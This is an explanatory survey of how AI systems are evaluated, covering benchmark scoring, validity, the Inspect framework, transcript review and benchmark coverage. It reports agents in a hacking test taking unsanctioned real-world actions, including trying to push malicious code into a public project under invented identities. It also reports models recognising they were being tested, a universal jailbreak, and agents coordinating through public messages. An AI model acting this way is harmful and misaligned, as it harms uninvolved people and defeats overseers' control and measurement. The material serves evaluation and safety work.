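# Evaluating AI systems: the tools, the standards and the people

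## What an AI evaluation consists of

AI evaluation means testing AI models and the systems built on them, and stating what the results show. Testers can check ordinary software against a specification, because it does roughly what its programmers wrote, but no specification lists the abilities of a large language model. Its developer trains it on an enormous amount of text, adjusts it with further training, and then has to test whether it can add up a bill, explain a contract or help someone break into a computer network.

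Much of this testing relies on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Since every model gets the same items, researchers can compare models and follow progress from year to year.

### One item, from the file to the score

GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K), from the AI company OpenAI, is among the simplest benchmarks. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) presented 8,500 word problems written by people, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They thought a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem, but the largest language models of the time could not. Most of the problems are for training, and 1,319 make up the test.

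In one test item, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 an egg. The question is how much she makes a day. The dataset pairs each question with a worked solution that ends with four hash signs and the final number. The first line of Janet's solution subtracts 3 and 4 from 16 to get 9 eggs, and the second multiplies 9 by 2 to get $18. Anyone can download the dataset from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

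A harness, the software that gives a model test questions and scores its answers, now turns the question into a prompt. Inspect Evals' *GSM8K*, part of a library of ready-made tests for the UK AI Security Institute's harness Inspect, starts with ten other problems and their solutions to show the model the form its reply should take. The rest of the prompt is an instruction to work step by step and finish with a line that reads "ANSWER:" and the result, then the question, then a reminder. EvalScope's *GSM8K*, the same test in another harness, uses four examples by default and has the model put the final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it.

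The model writes its reply, ideally a few lines of arithmetic followed by "ANSWER: 18". A rule extracts the 18 and compares it with the stored answer, which is also 18. A match earns one point and anything else earns none. After all 1,319 items, the harness adds up the points and divides by 1,319, so a model with 1,253 right answers gets an accuracy of 95.0%.

Extracting the answer from a model's reply can introduce scoring errors. XTuner, a toolkit for training language models, has two rules for doing this. The strict rule accepts a number only after four hash signs, and the flexible rule takes the last number in the text. Suppose the correct answer is 18 and a model ends its reply with "Janet makes $18 a day". The strict rule extracts nothing, so the model loses the point, while the flexible rule extracts 18. If the reply ends with "Janet makes $18 a day from 9 eggs" instead, the flexible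 rule extracts 9, and the correct reply counts as an error.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A model that added the 16 eggs to the $2 would also get 18, and it would earn full marks because the rule checks only the final number. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K to distinguish three things that people often confuse. The construct, which the paper calls the phenomenon, is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer short word problems from school mathematics. The metric is exact match. The file and the code contain only the task and the metric. Somebody has to argue that these measure reasoning, and the 16 + 2 shortcut slightly weakens that argument.

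By January 2025, leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that the top models' scores are too close together near the maximum for it to separate them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found saturation in nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they examined. GSM8K also contains errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found faults in about 5% of its items, including one that first gives the number of cow stalls as ten and later as twenty.

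### From a benchmark to an evaluation

A GSM8K score of 95% can only be interpreted once the purpose of the evaluation is known. An engineer who wants to know whether last night's training run damaged a model's arithmetic can run the benchmark as it stands, provided that every setting is the same as in the previous evaluation. A researcher who wants to know whether the model reasons or has memorised a public dataset needs new problems that cannot have been in the training data. A publisher who wants the model to tutor ten-year-olds has to read its explanations, because a child can learn a wrong method from them even if the final answer is correct.

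An evaluation consists of one or more benchmarks and decisions about what question to answer, which tests are relevant to it, how to run them and how to analyse the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in January 2026, divides the work into much the same stages. The question comes first because the other choices depend on it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* guide, the joint work of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to decide why they are testing, and then to define precisely the construct (what they want to measure), before they look for a benchmark.

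The purpose of an evaluation affects its settings more than any other part. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes a comparison between systems from a claim about the most that one system can do. A comparison requires the same tasks, scoring and budget for every system. A claim about the most a system can do requires the best prompts, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably find, and evaluators call the effort to find them elicitation. A setup that is fair for a comparison may well understate what the strongest system can do.

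The analysis also depends on the question the evaluation is meant to answer. An evaluator might let a model try each item five times and count the item as solved if any attempt succeeds. That makes some sense for a study of hacking, because an attacker can discard the failed attempts, but it would make no sense for the tutoring publisher.

People use these terms differently. The Network uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, and notes that others call that a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity. OpenAI adds "assessment" for a broader judgement that may also draw on interviews and documents.

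### Kinds of evaluation

GSM8K is a capability test, which measures what a model can do. Many capability tests still consist of one prompt and one reply, but models now also work as agents. To test an agent, the evaluator gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and a scaffold, the code that lets it take one step after another towards a goal. The test usually runs in a sandbox, an isolated computer where mistakes do no damage. The result depends on both the model and the scaffold.

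The longest tasks would take a person days or weeks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes tests of this sort, which often run on live services. People may step in when the agent hits an incidental obstacle, and they then study the logs closely instead of computing one average. One example is Anthropic's project to have its models write a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Methods for these tests are less settled. According to the Network's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members accept that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but how to do so remains an open question.

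Propensity tests estimate how likely a model is to behave in a certain way when it has the choice. A model may be able to deceive its users, for example, and never do so. OpenAI describes one such test by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Apollo put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead to the removal of its knowledge or block its release, and checked whether it would fail on purpose. GPT-5.5 answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning contained clear signs that it thought its alignment was being tested. The comparison samples contained no such signs. When a model suspects a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

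In safeguard tests, evaluators try to get past the protections around a model, such as filters, monitors and its training to refuse. This is known as red-teaming. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking, it found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that drew out prohibited content for all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. Safeguards can also make a capability test understate what a model can do, because a model that refuses a chemistry question scores zero on it even if it could have answered correctly.

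A successful jailbreak does not show whether the resulting text would help anyone do harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-team exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, and their reports for rarely including a baseline of what a motivated person could do with an ordinary web search. Uplift studies supply that baseline by giving one group of people access to a model, withholding it from another, and comparing their results on the same task. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists these studies, automated tests and expert red-teaming as the main methods for assessing misuse in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

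The design works just as well for harmless questions, such as whether an assistant makes programmers faster. It can also show that the assistant makes them slower. That is one reason *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label, because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

### Coverage, validity and reproducibility

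How useful any test's result is depends on four properties. Coverage is the share of the relevant abilities, risks, languages and uses that a set of tests includes. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about what the testers say they are measuring. External validity is the degree to which the result holds in real use. Reproducibility is whether the same people or others get the same result when they repeat the evaluation.

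A test can have any one of four properties without the other three: reproducible results, correct scoring, broad coverage of its subject, and the ability to predict performance in real use. Reproducibility is the easiest to achieve alone. Suppose a tester checks a model's medical knowledge with ten questions about bones, and the answer key is shifted down one row. Everyone who runs the test gets the same 10%, but that score is wrong, the questions cover only a small part of medicine, and nobody could use the result to predict how the model would do in a clinic.

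Suppose a bank tests its chatbot with questions about every product it sells, in every language its customers speak. The coverage is complete, but the bank has passers-by mark the replies and gives them no instructions. They reward politeness, so the marks don't show whether the advice is sound, and other passers-by would give different marks. The questions are also written in tidy sentences that a worried customer wouldn't type.

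An evaluation can have construct validity but lack the other qualities. For example, a teacher might spend an afternoon questioning a model about fractions to see whether it could work as a tutor. She makes up each problem on the spot and follows every answer with a harder one until she is sure that the model is not reciting. Her verdict is good evidence about how well the model reasons with fractions. But she keeps no notes, so nobody can repeat the session. Fractions are also a small part of what the tutor would have to teach, and the model might still fail on a real pupil's half-finished, misspelt questions.

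An evaluation can also have external validity but lack the other qualities. A shop tries a model on one week's real refund requests, and the model goes on to settle about the same share correctly over the following months. The shop then advertises the figure as proof that the model reasons well, which it isn't, because refunds follow a template. The test also covers only one task in one language, and no one can run it again because the shop saved neither the requests nor the version of the model.

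The results in the teacher and shop cases are not reproducible because nobody can repeat the test. If the results had instead varied widely between runs, they could not have been good evidence of anything. The four properties are therefore separate but not wholly independent.

Other lists overlap with this one. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) want evaluations to have internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) keeps the first three. Internal validity means the result comes from what is being tested, not from an accident of the setup such as the clerk's misplaced answer key.

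### Who evaluates, and what depends on it

Developers run the most tests, since they test during training as well as before release. Benchmark scores help them decide which changes improve a model. For the most serious risks, several large developers have published frameworks that tie safeguards to levels of ability. For example, a company commits to tighter security and closer monitoring if tests indicate that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. In 2025 some developers applied the stricter measures because they could not rule out, from their tests, that a new model had reached that level.

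Governments have their own evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and their findings inform policy and developers' precautions. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them.

Independent groups such as Apollo Research and METR do similar work outside government. METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete at a given level of reliability, measuring length by the time a person would need. University researchers build many of the benchmarks and run uplift studies. Assurance firms check AI systems for paying clients and give those clients, or the clients' customers and regulators, evidence on whether to trust a system. All of these are third-party evaluators as long as they neither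 built nor sell what they test.

The last group is the companies and public bodies that deploy AI. NIST counts them among the organisations that evaluate AI, and lists procurement among the decisions that results should inform. A buyer can start from published scores, but the choice often depends on something no public benchmark contains. The Network gives the example of a firm that screens job applicants with AI. The firm may care most about not missing strong candidates, or about filtering out unqualified ones, and a system that is better at the first can be worse at the second.

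## The software that runs evaluations

A short script can run a benchmark like GSM8K, but its author has to rewrite it for each new benchmark and for models from other companies, and it doesn't provide a computer for agents that need one. An evaluation framework is software that handles the parts these tests have in common. One of the most widely used is Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released as open source in May 2024.

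### How Inspect works

An Inspect evaluation has three main components: a dataset, one or more solvers, and a scorer. According to the framework's documentation, UK AISI's *Inspect*, the dataset is typically a table with an input column and a target column. The target is either the right answer or guidance for whoever grades the reply. Each solver is a step in getting the model's answer, and the scorer judges that answer against the target.

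The documentation illustrates this with the Sally-Anne test, which measures whether someone understands that other people can hold false beliefs. In one item, Hannah and Noah are on a patio, and a sweater is in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The input ends with the question of where Hannah will look for the sweater, and the target is "pantry".

Three solvers then run in order. The first adds an instruction to reason step by step, the second sends the prompt and collects the reply, and the third has the model criticise its reply and improve it. Since the final answer may be several sentences long, the example uses a language model as the scorer instead of a matching rule. The code is short, and the evaluator chooses which company's model to test by typing the model's name on the command line.

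The same model might get a different score on the same items if the evaluator removed the self-critique step. To test an agent, the evaluator uses a scaffold as the solver or connects an agent built with other software. Inspect also has a solver that gives the task to a person, so researchers can measure how well people do the same task.

An agent also needs a computer to act on, because the model only produces text. When that text is a request to run a command, Inspect runs the command and returns the output to the model, which generates the next step. The command can run in a sandbox instead of on the researcher's machine, and UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* provides the tools for this. The evaluator can also set rules for approving particular actions and limit the length of a run.

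Inspect logs the messages, tool calls and scores, so an evaluator can tell whether a score of zero came from a wrong answer or a crashed tool.

### Why evaluators share a framework

In November 2024, UK AISI counted more than 50 contributors to Inspect. By June 2026 there were over 240, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, and the companion library Inspect Evals had over 200 ready-made evaluations. Other government institutions also use Inspect, and METR has built its own cloud platform on top of it.

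Apollo Research switched to Inspect after a three-month trial, although it had already run tens of thousands of samples on its own framework. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, it explained that its evaluators had found it painful to convert their tests for partners who used other software, and that they saw little sense in every group solving problems such as secure sandboxing alone. The switch meant that Apollo would lose control over design decisions, wait longer for new features and spend perhaps weeks moving its existing tests. Apollo also preferred its own framework's stricter checks on data types, which catch some programming errors early.

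The Inspect team's quick responses helped persuade Apollo to adopt the software. The team often answered complex questions within minutes or hours, and it added many requested features by the next morning. UK AISI now quotes Apollo on features that would have taken Apollo months to build, such as secure sandboxes, but Apollo was describing features it expected Inspect to gain, so its decision depended on the small team as much as on the software. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect and led that team, has since founded Meridian Labs, which works with UK AISI on related tools.

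### What a serious evaluator needs besides the framework

Running a question-and-answer benchmark takes little more than Inspect, an ordinary computer and an account with a model provider. Most tests in Inspect Evals need only half a gigabyte of free memory, though some agent tests need up to 32 gigabytes. An institute that tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities needs a much larger setup, and UK AISI found that each team tends to build its own from scratch and rarely documents it. UK AISI's Engineering Playbook, published in June 2026, divides the work into five layers.

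The first layer, Evaluate, is the evaluation framework. The Isolate layer covers the places where untrusted code runs. Containment should match the risk, since a model that sorts a spreadsheet needs less of it than one that is trying to break into a simulated company network.

The Connect layer sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call. If every researcher has their own key to every provider, nobody can tell who sent what or stop a faulty script from spending the month's budget overnight. A shared gateway lets the organisation audit calls and control costs without making researchers wait.

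Run is the platform researchers use every day, and it provides their machines, data and computing power. Scale is for the largest open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download). Somebody has to host such a model before anyone can test it, and the largest need hardware comparable to a supercomputer.

UK AISI suggests that other organisations use the five layers as a reference design, and links to its code where that is public. A small evaluator using the design would still have to pay for the machines and find the engineers.

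### Other frameworks, and who owns them

Researchers who train models often use the Language Model Evaluation Harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. It covers many academic benchmarks and works well for quick, repeated checks during training. For multiple-choice questions, it can take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as the answer, without needing a written reply. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) calls this method efficient and easy to reproduce, but warns that it can favour models that happen to suit the benchmark's format. Companies that sell access to their models also often withhold these probabilities. The harness is better suited to single questions than to testing agents, and its score for a model can differ from another harness's score on the same benchmark.

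Stanford University first published HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) in 2022 because laboratories were testing their models on different benchmarks and mostly reporting accuracy. HELM put many models through the same tasks with the same prompts, and it also measured qualities such as bias, toxicity and how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy. Uniform prompts make the comparison fair, but they can understate the ability of a model that would do better with other instructions.

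Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, is meant for people checking a product. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority set up the foundation. Moonshot combines benchmarks with red-teaming in a web interface, so a tester who doesn't program can use it on a chatbot. It is less suited to agents that work for hours with many tools.

Commercial platforms also start from the product. A company with a customer-service assistant wants to know whether last week's change to the prompt made the assistant worse at handling refunds, which general benchmarks can't measure. LangSmith, from the company LangChain, records each step the assistant takes. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) list LangSmith with Langfuse, Arize Phoenix, Weights & Biases Weave and AgentOps as platforms for inspecting such records, finding faults and monitoring applications. LangSmith and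 Langfuse can also run experiments on stored examples and score live traffic.

Braintrust lets a team compare versions of its product on its own examples. Promptfoo runs tests and simulated attacks from the command line. DeepEval, from Confident AI, lets programmers write checks on a model's replies much like ordinary software tests.

Many of these tools come with ready-made metrics, which are convenient but easy to trust too much. El Filali and Bedar use the example of ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a reply shares with a reference text. If an assistant tells a customer "you can return this within 30 days" when the correct number is 14, its reply still shares nearly every word with the correct policy. El Filali and Bedar consider reading failed cases by hand and sorting them by cause the most important activity in evaluation.

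Several of the platforms have changed hands. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers, bought Weights & Biases in 2025. The database company ClickHouse announced in January 2026 that it had acquired Langfuse, and in March OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo. The OpenAI deal raises the clearest conflict of interest, because customers can use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with its competitors' models.

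A change of owner does not by itself make a tool's scores wrong, and anyone can inspect the scoring code if the tool is open source. But the owner decides which models and features get attention first. On a hosted platform, the owner may also hold customers' test questions and records of where each model fails, which would be valuable to a company that trains models. Customers can reduce their dependence on the owner by keeping their own copies of the test questions and logs in a format other software can read.

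### Reading what the agent did

Agents now produce logs far too long for people to read in full. Pilditch and colleagues describe a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to turn a research brief into a finished machine-learning paper. The agent delegated work to other agents 79 times, received 57 messages from a human operator and generated almost 13 million tokens, the units of text that models process. Reading that much text at an ordinary speed would take a person about four months of full-time work.

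UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long, and reports problems including refusals and faulty tool use. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could not read every transcript by hand when it looked for cheating. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system built on Inspect in which language models read the transcripts first.

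A final score can mislead badly if nobody examines the runs behind it. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks at a computer's command line, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored lower than the older GPT-5 Codex. The research organisation Transluce reran the test and found a gap of 11.4 percentage points. *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) uses Transluce's own tool, Docent, to compare one model's failures with the other's successes on the same tasks.

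The newer model ran out of time in 49% of attempts and the older one in 29%, and the instructions never mentioned a time limit. On the tasks where neither ran out of time, the newer model scored 7 points higher. This suggests that the original gap was largely due to differences in speed, but it doesn't prove that the newer model is better, since those tasks may differ from the rest.

Inspect Scout, which UK AISI built with Meridian Labs, does this kind of reading with scanners, small functions that each look for one thing in every transcript. A scanner can search for a fixed pattern, such as an error message, or ask a language model a question about the text. The examples in UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* include refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and attempts to call a tool that isn't there. An agent that keeps calling a missing tool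 may have the ability being tested, so the evaluator can add the tool and run the test again.

UK AISI recommends that analysts read some transcripts themselves before designing a scanner, then check a sample of its results against human judgement. According to Meridian Labs, Inspect Scout also accepts records from LangSmith, Phoenix and Weave, so a company can keep its tests on a commercial platform and analyse them elsewhere.

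Transect, which UK AISI released in October 2026, builds on Scout and is designed for following a single long run. It shows the agent's activities, its token use and the work it gave to other agents on one timeline, where each label links to the transcript passage it is based on. Some of Transect's scanners only extract recorded facts, such as an operator's message. Others use language models to label what the agent was doing, with categories that evaluators define in advance for each family of tests.

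In the research run, the labels showed a lot of operational work and manuscript writing but little sign of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses, which a reader of the finished paper could easily have missed. Delegated agents produced 89% of the tokens, and Transect classifies those agents by the instructions they received, so their labels may not match what they did.

Automated reading of transcripts can introduce errors. Analysts choose the judging model, the categories and how much text the model sees at once, and Pilditch and colleagues warn that a series of reasonable choices can lead to a finding nobody else can reproduce. Transect can run one model several times or run several models, but every run may produce the same wrong label. Coding agents that analyse transcripts can also misread data or pick convenient examples, as Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) points out,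 and these mistakes don't show in the conclusion. Transluce therefore has the agent set out its analysis as a plan that a person can check step by step.

### Who looks after the shared tests

The code that researchers publish with a benchmark often stops working after they move on. Inspect Evals is a project that puts these benchmarks in a common format and maintains the code. UK AISI, Canada's Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact started it together in November 2024, and Arcadia Impact managed it from January 2025 under contract to UK AISI. Governments and independent evaluators came to rely on it, but its budget stayed very small.

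In autumn 2025, Arcadia expected £53,000 from UK AISI for three months. It had asked for enough to raise its staff from 1.5 full-time posts to 3, but budget limits and a new requirement to include value-added tax reduced its staff to 1.2. Arcadia estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineers' time to answer most bug reports and code submissions within three days, and it was on course to have fewer than 45.

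Arcadia gave these figures in an appeal for $50,000, so it had reason to stress the shortage, but it also reported problems described by eight users at UK AISI and CAISI. Some didn't trust the tests and repeated the quality checks themselves. Evaluations crashed, or a badly configured tool spoiled the results without any error message. An update to outside software could stop a test from working or change its behaviour without anyone noticing. Some of these tests serve as evidence on new models before release, which their original authors never planned for.

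Individual donors helped close the funding gap. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, gave $10,000 and said a large funder should be giving the project hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

The collection grew from over 90 evaluations in September 2025 to over 200 by June 2026. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains it and accepts code changes only from contributors it has approved in advance (*Inspect Evals*, 2026). Others can report faults and upload the logs that demonstrate them.

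The notice gives no reason for the restriction. Workload is a likely reason, since Arcadia had already found that more contributors meant more code to review, and a faulty change can alter scores for everyone who uses the test. Outsiders can still add a new evaluation to a public register, which links to code they host themselves. This spares the maintainers some work and leaves more of the checking to users. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues, 2026) argues for open source on the grounds that builders can start from existing tasks and put their effort into expertise and validation. Builders save that effort only if someone maintains the existing tasks.

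### When containment fails

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems during a routine hacking test, which set agents a challenge inside a simulated network. The team reviewed all 122 runs, which involved seven models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

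Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting real-world harm.

None of the agents broke out of the sandbox, which separated them from UK AISI's other systems. The evaluators had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The evaluators had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. Such settings were common practice, and UK AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider them as models became more capable.

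The test had other faults. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed, so the error can't be the whole explanation. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and UK AISI cannot yet say how far the agents believed the whole situation was fictional.

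The 19 actions are a poor basis for estimating how often this would happen elsewhere. Most came from one sustained effort by one agent, and the runs were not independent. An agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. This is a measurement problem as well as a security problem, because later runs no longer start from the same point as earlier ones.

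Other evaluators' failures had different causes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts three incidents in which the company's models gained access to real computer systems because a third party had misconfigured the test environment. Anthropic blames both operational security and its models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes an environment with a fictional company whose name, through an oversight, matched a real internet domain.

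Information can also leak into a sandbox. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the open-source agent OpenClaw worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator when the institute put it in a sandbox in April 2026.

UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the July incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had made three changes and could resume most of its evaluations. Evaluators must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Monitoring follows each test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the test's scope, whereas the July alert came from general security monitoring after the agents had acted. The institute also reviewed how it designs tests, assuming that a capable model may try to go beyond its task.

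The tighter controls can make an evaluation underestimate what an agent can do, because an agent restricted to a few approved sites may do worse than it would if a real attacker gave it the whole internet. UK AISI wants fine-grained controls that keep as much realism as possible, so evaluators have to decide for each test which connections an agent needs.

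## How much of what matters the benchmarks cover

Inspect Evals has over 200 ready-made evaluations, but a hospital or a regulator can't tell from that number whether any of them tests what it cares about. To measure coverage, a researcher lists what evaluators ought to test, matches existing tests to the entries on the list, and counts the entries that have none. The result depends heavily on the list, and also on what the researcher counts.

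Suppose a health service wants an assistant that can do five tasks in each of four languages, which makes a grid of 20 cells. The service collects 2,000 test items. Forty are chess puzzles, which don't fit any cell, and the other 1,960 are distributed as follows.

| | English | Hindi | Swahili | Welsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer factual questions | 380 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Summarise a letter | 380 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
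| Work out a dose | 380 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explain a form | 380 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse a dangerous request | 380 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Coverage is 98% if measured by the share of items that test something the service wants. It is 100% if measured by abilities or languages alone, because each ability and each language has at least one test. Measured by cells, it is only 40%, because eight of the 20 contain any items, and it drops to 25% if a cell needs at least 50 items to count. The service could also weight the cells by use. If 80% of conversations are in English and people use the five abilities equally often in each language, the filled cells account for 84% of use.

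These figures are all correct, but the service can't learn from any of them whether the assistant refuses a dangerous request in Welsh. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends testing across languages because safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system.

### HELM's list of scenarios

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, which introduced HELM, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) started by listing scenarios to test, whereas benchmark collections usually grow by adding whatever datasets exist. Each scenario combines a task, a subject area and a language, such as summarising news in English. They chose 16 core scenarios, partly for breadth and partly for feasibility, and checked which of these anyone had already tried on each of 30 models.

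Before Liang and colleagues' study, models had been tested on an average of 17.9% of its core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. Liang and colleagues raised the average to 96.0% by running the tests themselves, and technical problems with particular models prevented the remaining tests. They also aimed to take seven kinds of measurement for every core scenario, and did so for 98 of the 112 combinations. The whole study, including scenarios outside the core, cost $38,001 in fees for commercial models and used about 19,500 GPU hours.

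The 96% is a share of HELM's own core list, and every scenario on that list was in English. Liang and colleagues acknowledged this and named what was missing, which is an advantage of writing the list first. The figure also describes the models of 2022. Stanford put the HELM software into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* documentation.

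### Kinds of risk

Coverage looks much worse when measured against a regulator's list. The European Union's code of practice turns the AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models into concrete commitments. It names 13 capabilities and nine propensities that matter for large-scale risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to match 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks to these 22 categories. On a sample of 597 questions that experts had also labelled, the model's agreement with them, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 would be perfect.

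More than 100,000 questions fell under the tendency to hallucinate, about 56,000 under discriminatory bias and about 36,000 under unreliable performance. Offensive hacking had 31, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats had 17, and autonomy had five. Five categories had no questions at all:

- evading human oversight
- self-replication or self-improvement
- automated AI research and development
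- colluding with other AI systems
- failing to coordinate, or coming into conflict, with other AI systems

Even the topics with many questions are covered less well than the counts suggest. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, because the study treats any wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. This puts a model that never learned a date in the same category as one that invents a court case. BBQ, a single benchmark, supplies 96% of the bias questions and covers nine protected characteristics from a mostly Western point of view.

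Almost every question that Gemini labeled as testing the tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. Gemini gave that label to 1,852 of the exam's questions, and gave the hallucination label to exactly as many. Exam questions seem unlikely to detect harmful tendencies, so Gemini may well have attached the same group of labels to most of the set.

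Prandi and colleagues then grouped the categories into four broad risks. Harmful manipulation had 88.2% coverage, and the other three had 1.7% or less. The manipulation figure is so high because they counted questions on hallucination and bias towards it. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

The zeros are accurate for these six benchmarks, but they don't mean that nobody tests for the missing abilities. The study aimed to examine the evidence developers most often publish, so it left out specialised and confidential tests, such as those by METR and Apollo Research. It also left out tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity group, although the study's own review of company documents shows that OpenAI and Anthropic use them. Public benchmarks such as MLE-Bench and MLGym have agents do machine-learning work, so including them would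 put something in the empty category for AI research.

A regulator can't fill the gaps just by combining specialised tests, because organisations use different attack methods, numbers of attempts and graders. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no protocol that covered several kinds of safety and that evaluators had applied consistently across the leading models.

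### Jobs and languages

For work, the obvious list to compare benchmarks against is a catalogue of occupations. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) uses O\*NET, a US government database of jobs and the activities they involve. The researchers collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks in total, and had GPT-5 match a sample of 10,288 tasks to the database. Human annotators agreed with about 90% of the matches they checked.

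Coverage is the share of entries on a list that at least one benchmark task reaches. The benchmarks covered 56.5% of the list of fields of work and 85.4% of the list of skills, such as getting information or coordinating with others. Coverage of skills was higher because one task in a narrow field can use several general skills.

These lists seem coarse, since 56.5% is 13 out of 23 job families and 85.4% is 35 out of 41 work activities. One suitable task can be enough for a whole family to count as covered. The lists also include physical work, so 100% would be a strange target for software agents.

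Computing and mathematics has by far the largest share of benchmark examples, although it accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Management gets 1.4% of the examples and law 0.3%, although Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. They attribute the imbalance to convenience, because it is easier to write clear instructions for programming tasks and check the results. Larger benchmarks don't necessarily cover more fields. GDPval, with 220 tasks, covers 47.8% of the fields, while SWE-bench, with 2,294 programming tasks, covers 13.0%.

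Coverage can also be thin within a single occupation. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) counts economists among the occupations its benchmark represents, with 114 items and a score of 0.88, but those items relate to only two of the ten relevant work activities. It would be badly wrong to conclude that AI does 88% of an economist's job. The paper also counts payroll clerks as represented, based on three items that relate to one of six activities.

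Fewer counts are available by language. Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined in their study of saturation, 44 were in English only. The imbalance among widely used benchmarks is probably larger, because the team searched specifically for multilingual tests to make a comparison possible. A multilingual benchmark does not necessarily cover every ability in every language, as the health service's grid illustrates. Several companies pledged at the 2026 AI Impact Summit in India to improve multilingual testing, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

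### When the tests become too easy

A benchmark can test the right subject and still leave out the difficult part, as GSM8K does for today's leading models. Any measure of coverage should therefore include difficulty. Coverage falls as models saturate a benchmark, even when the list of what matters and the tests stay the same.

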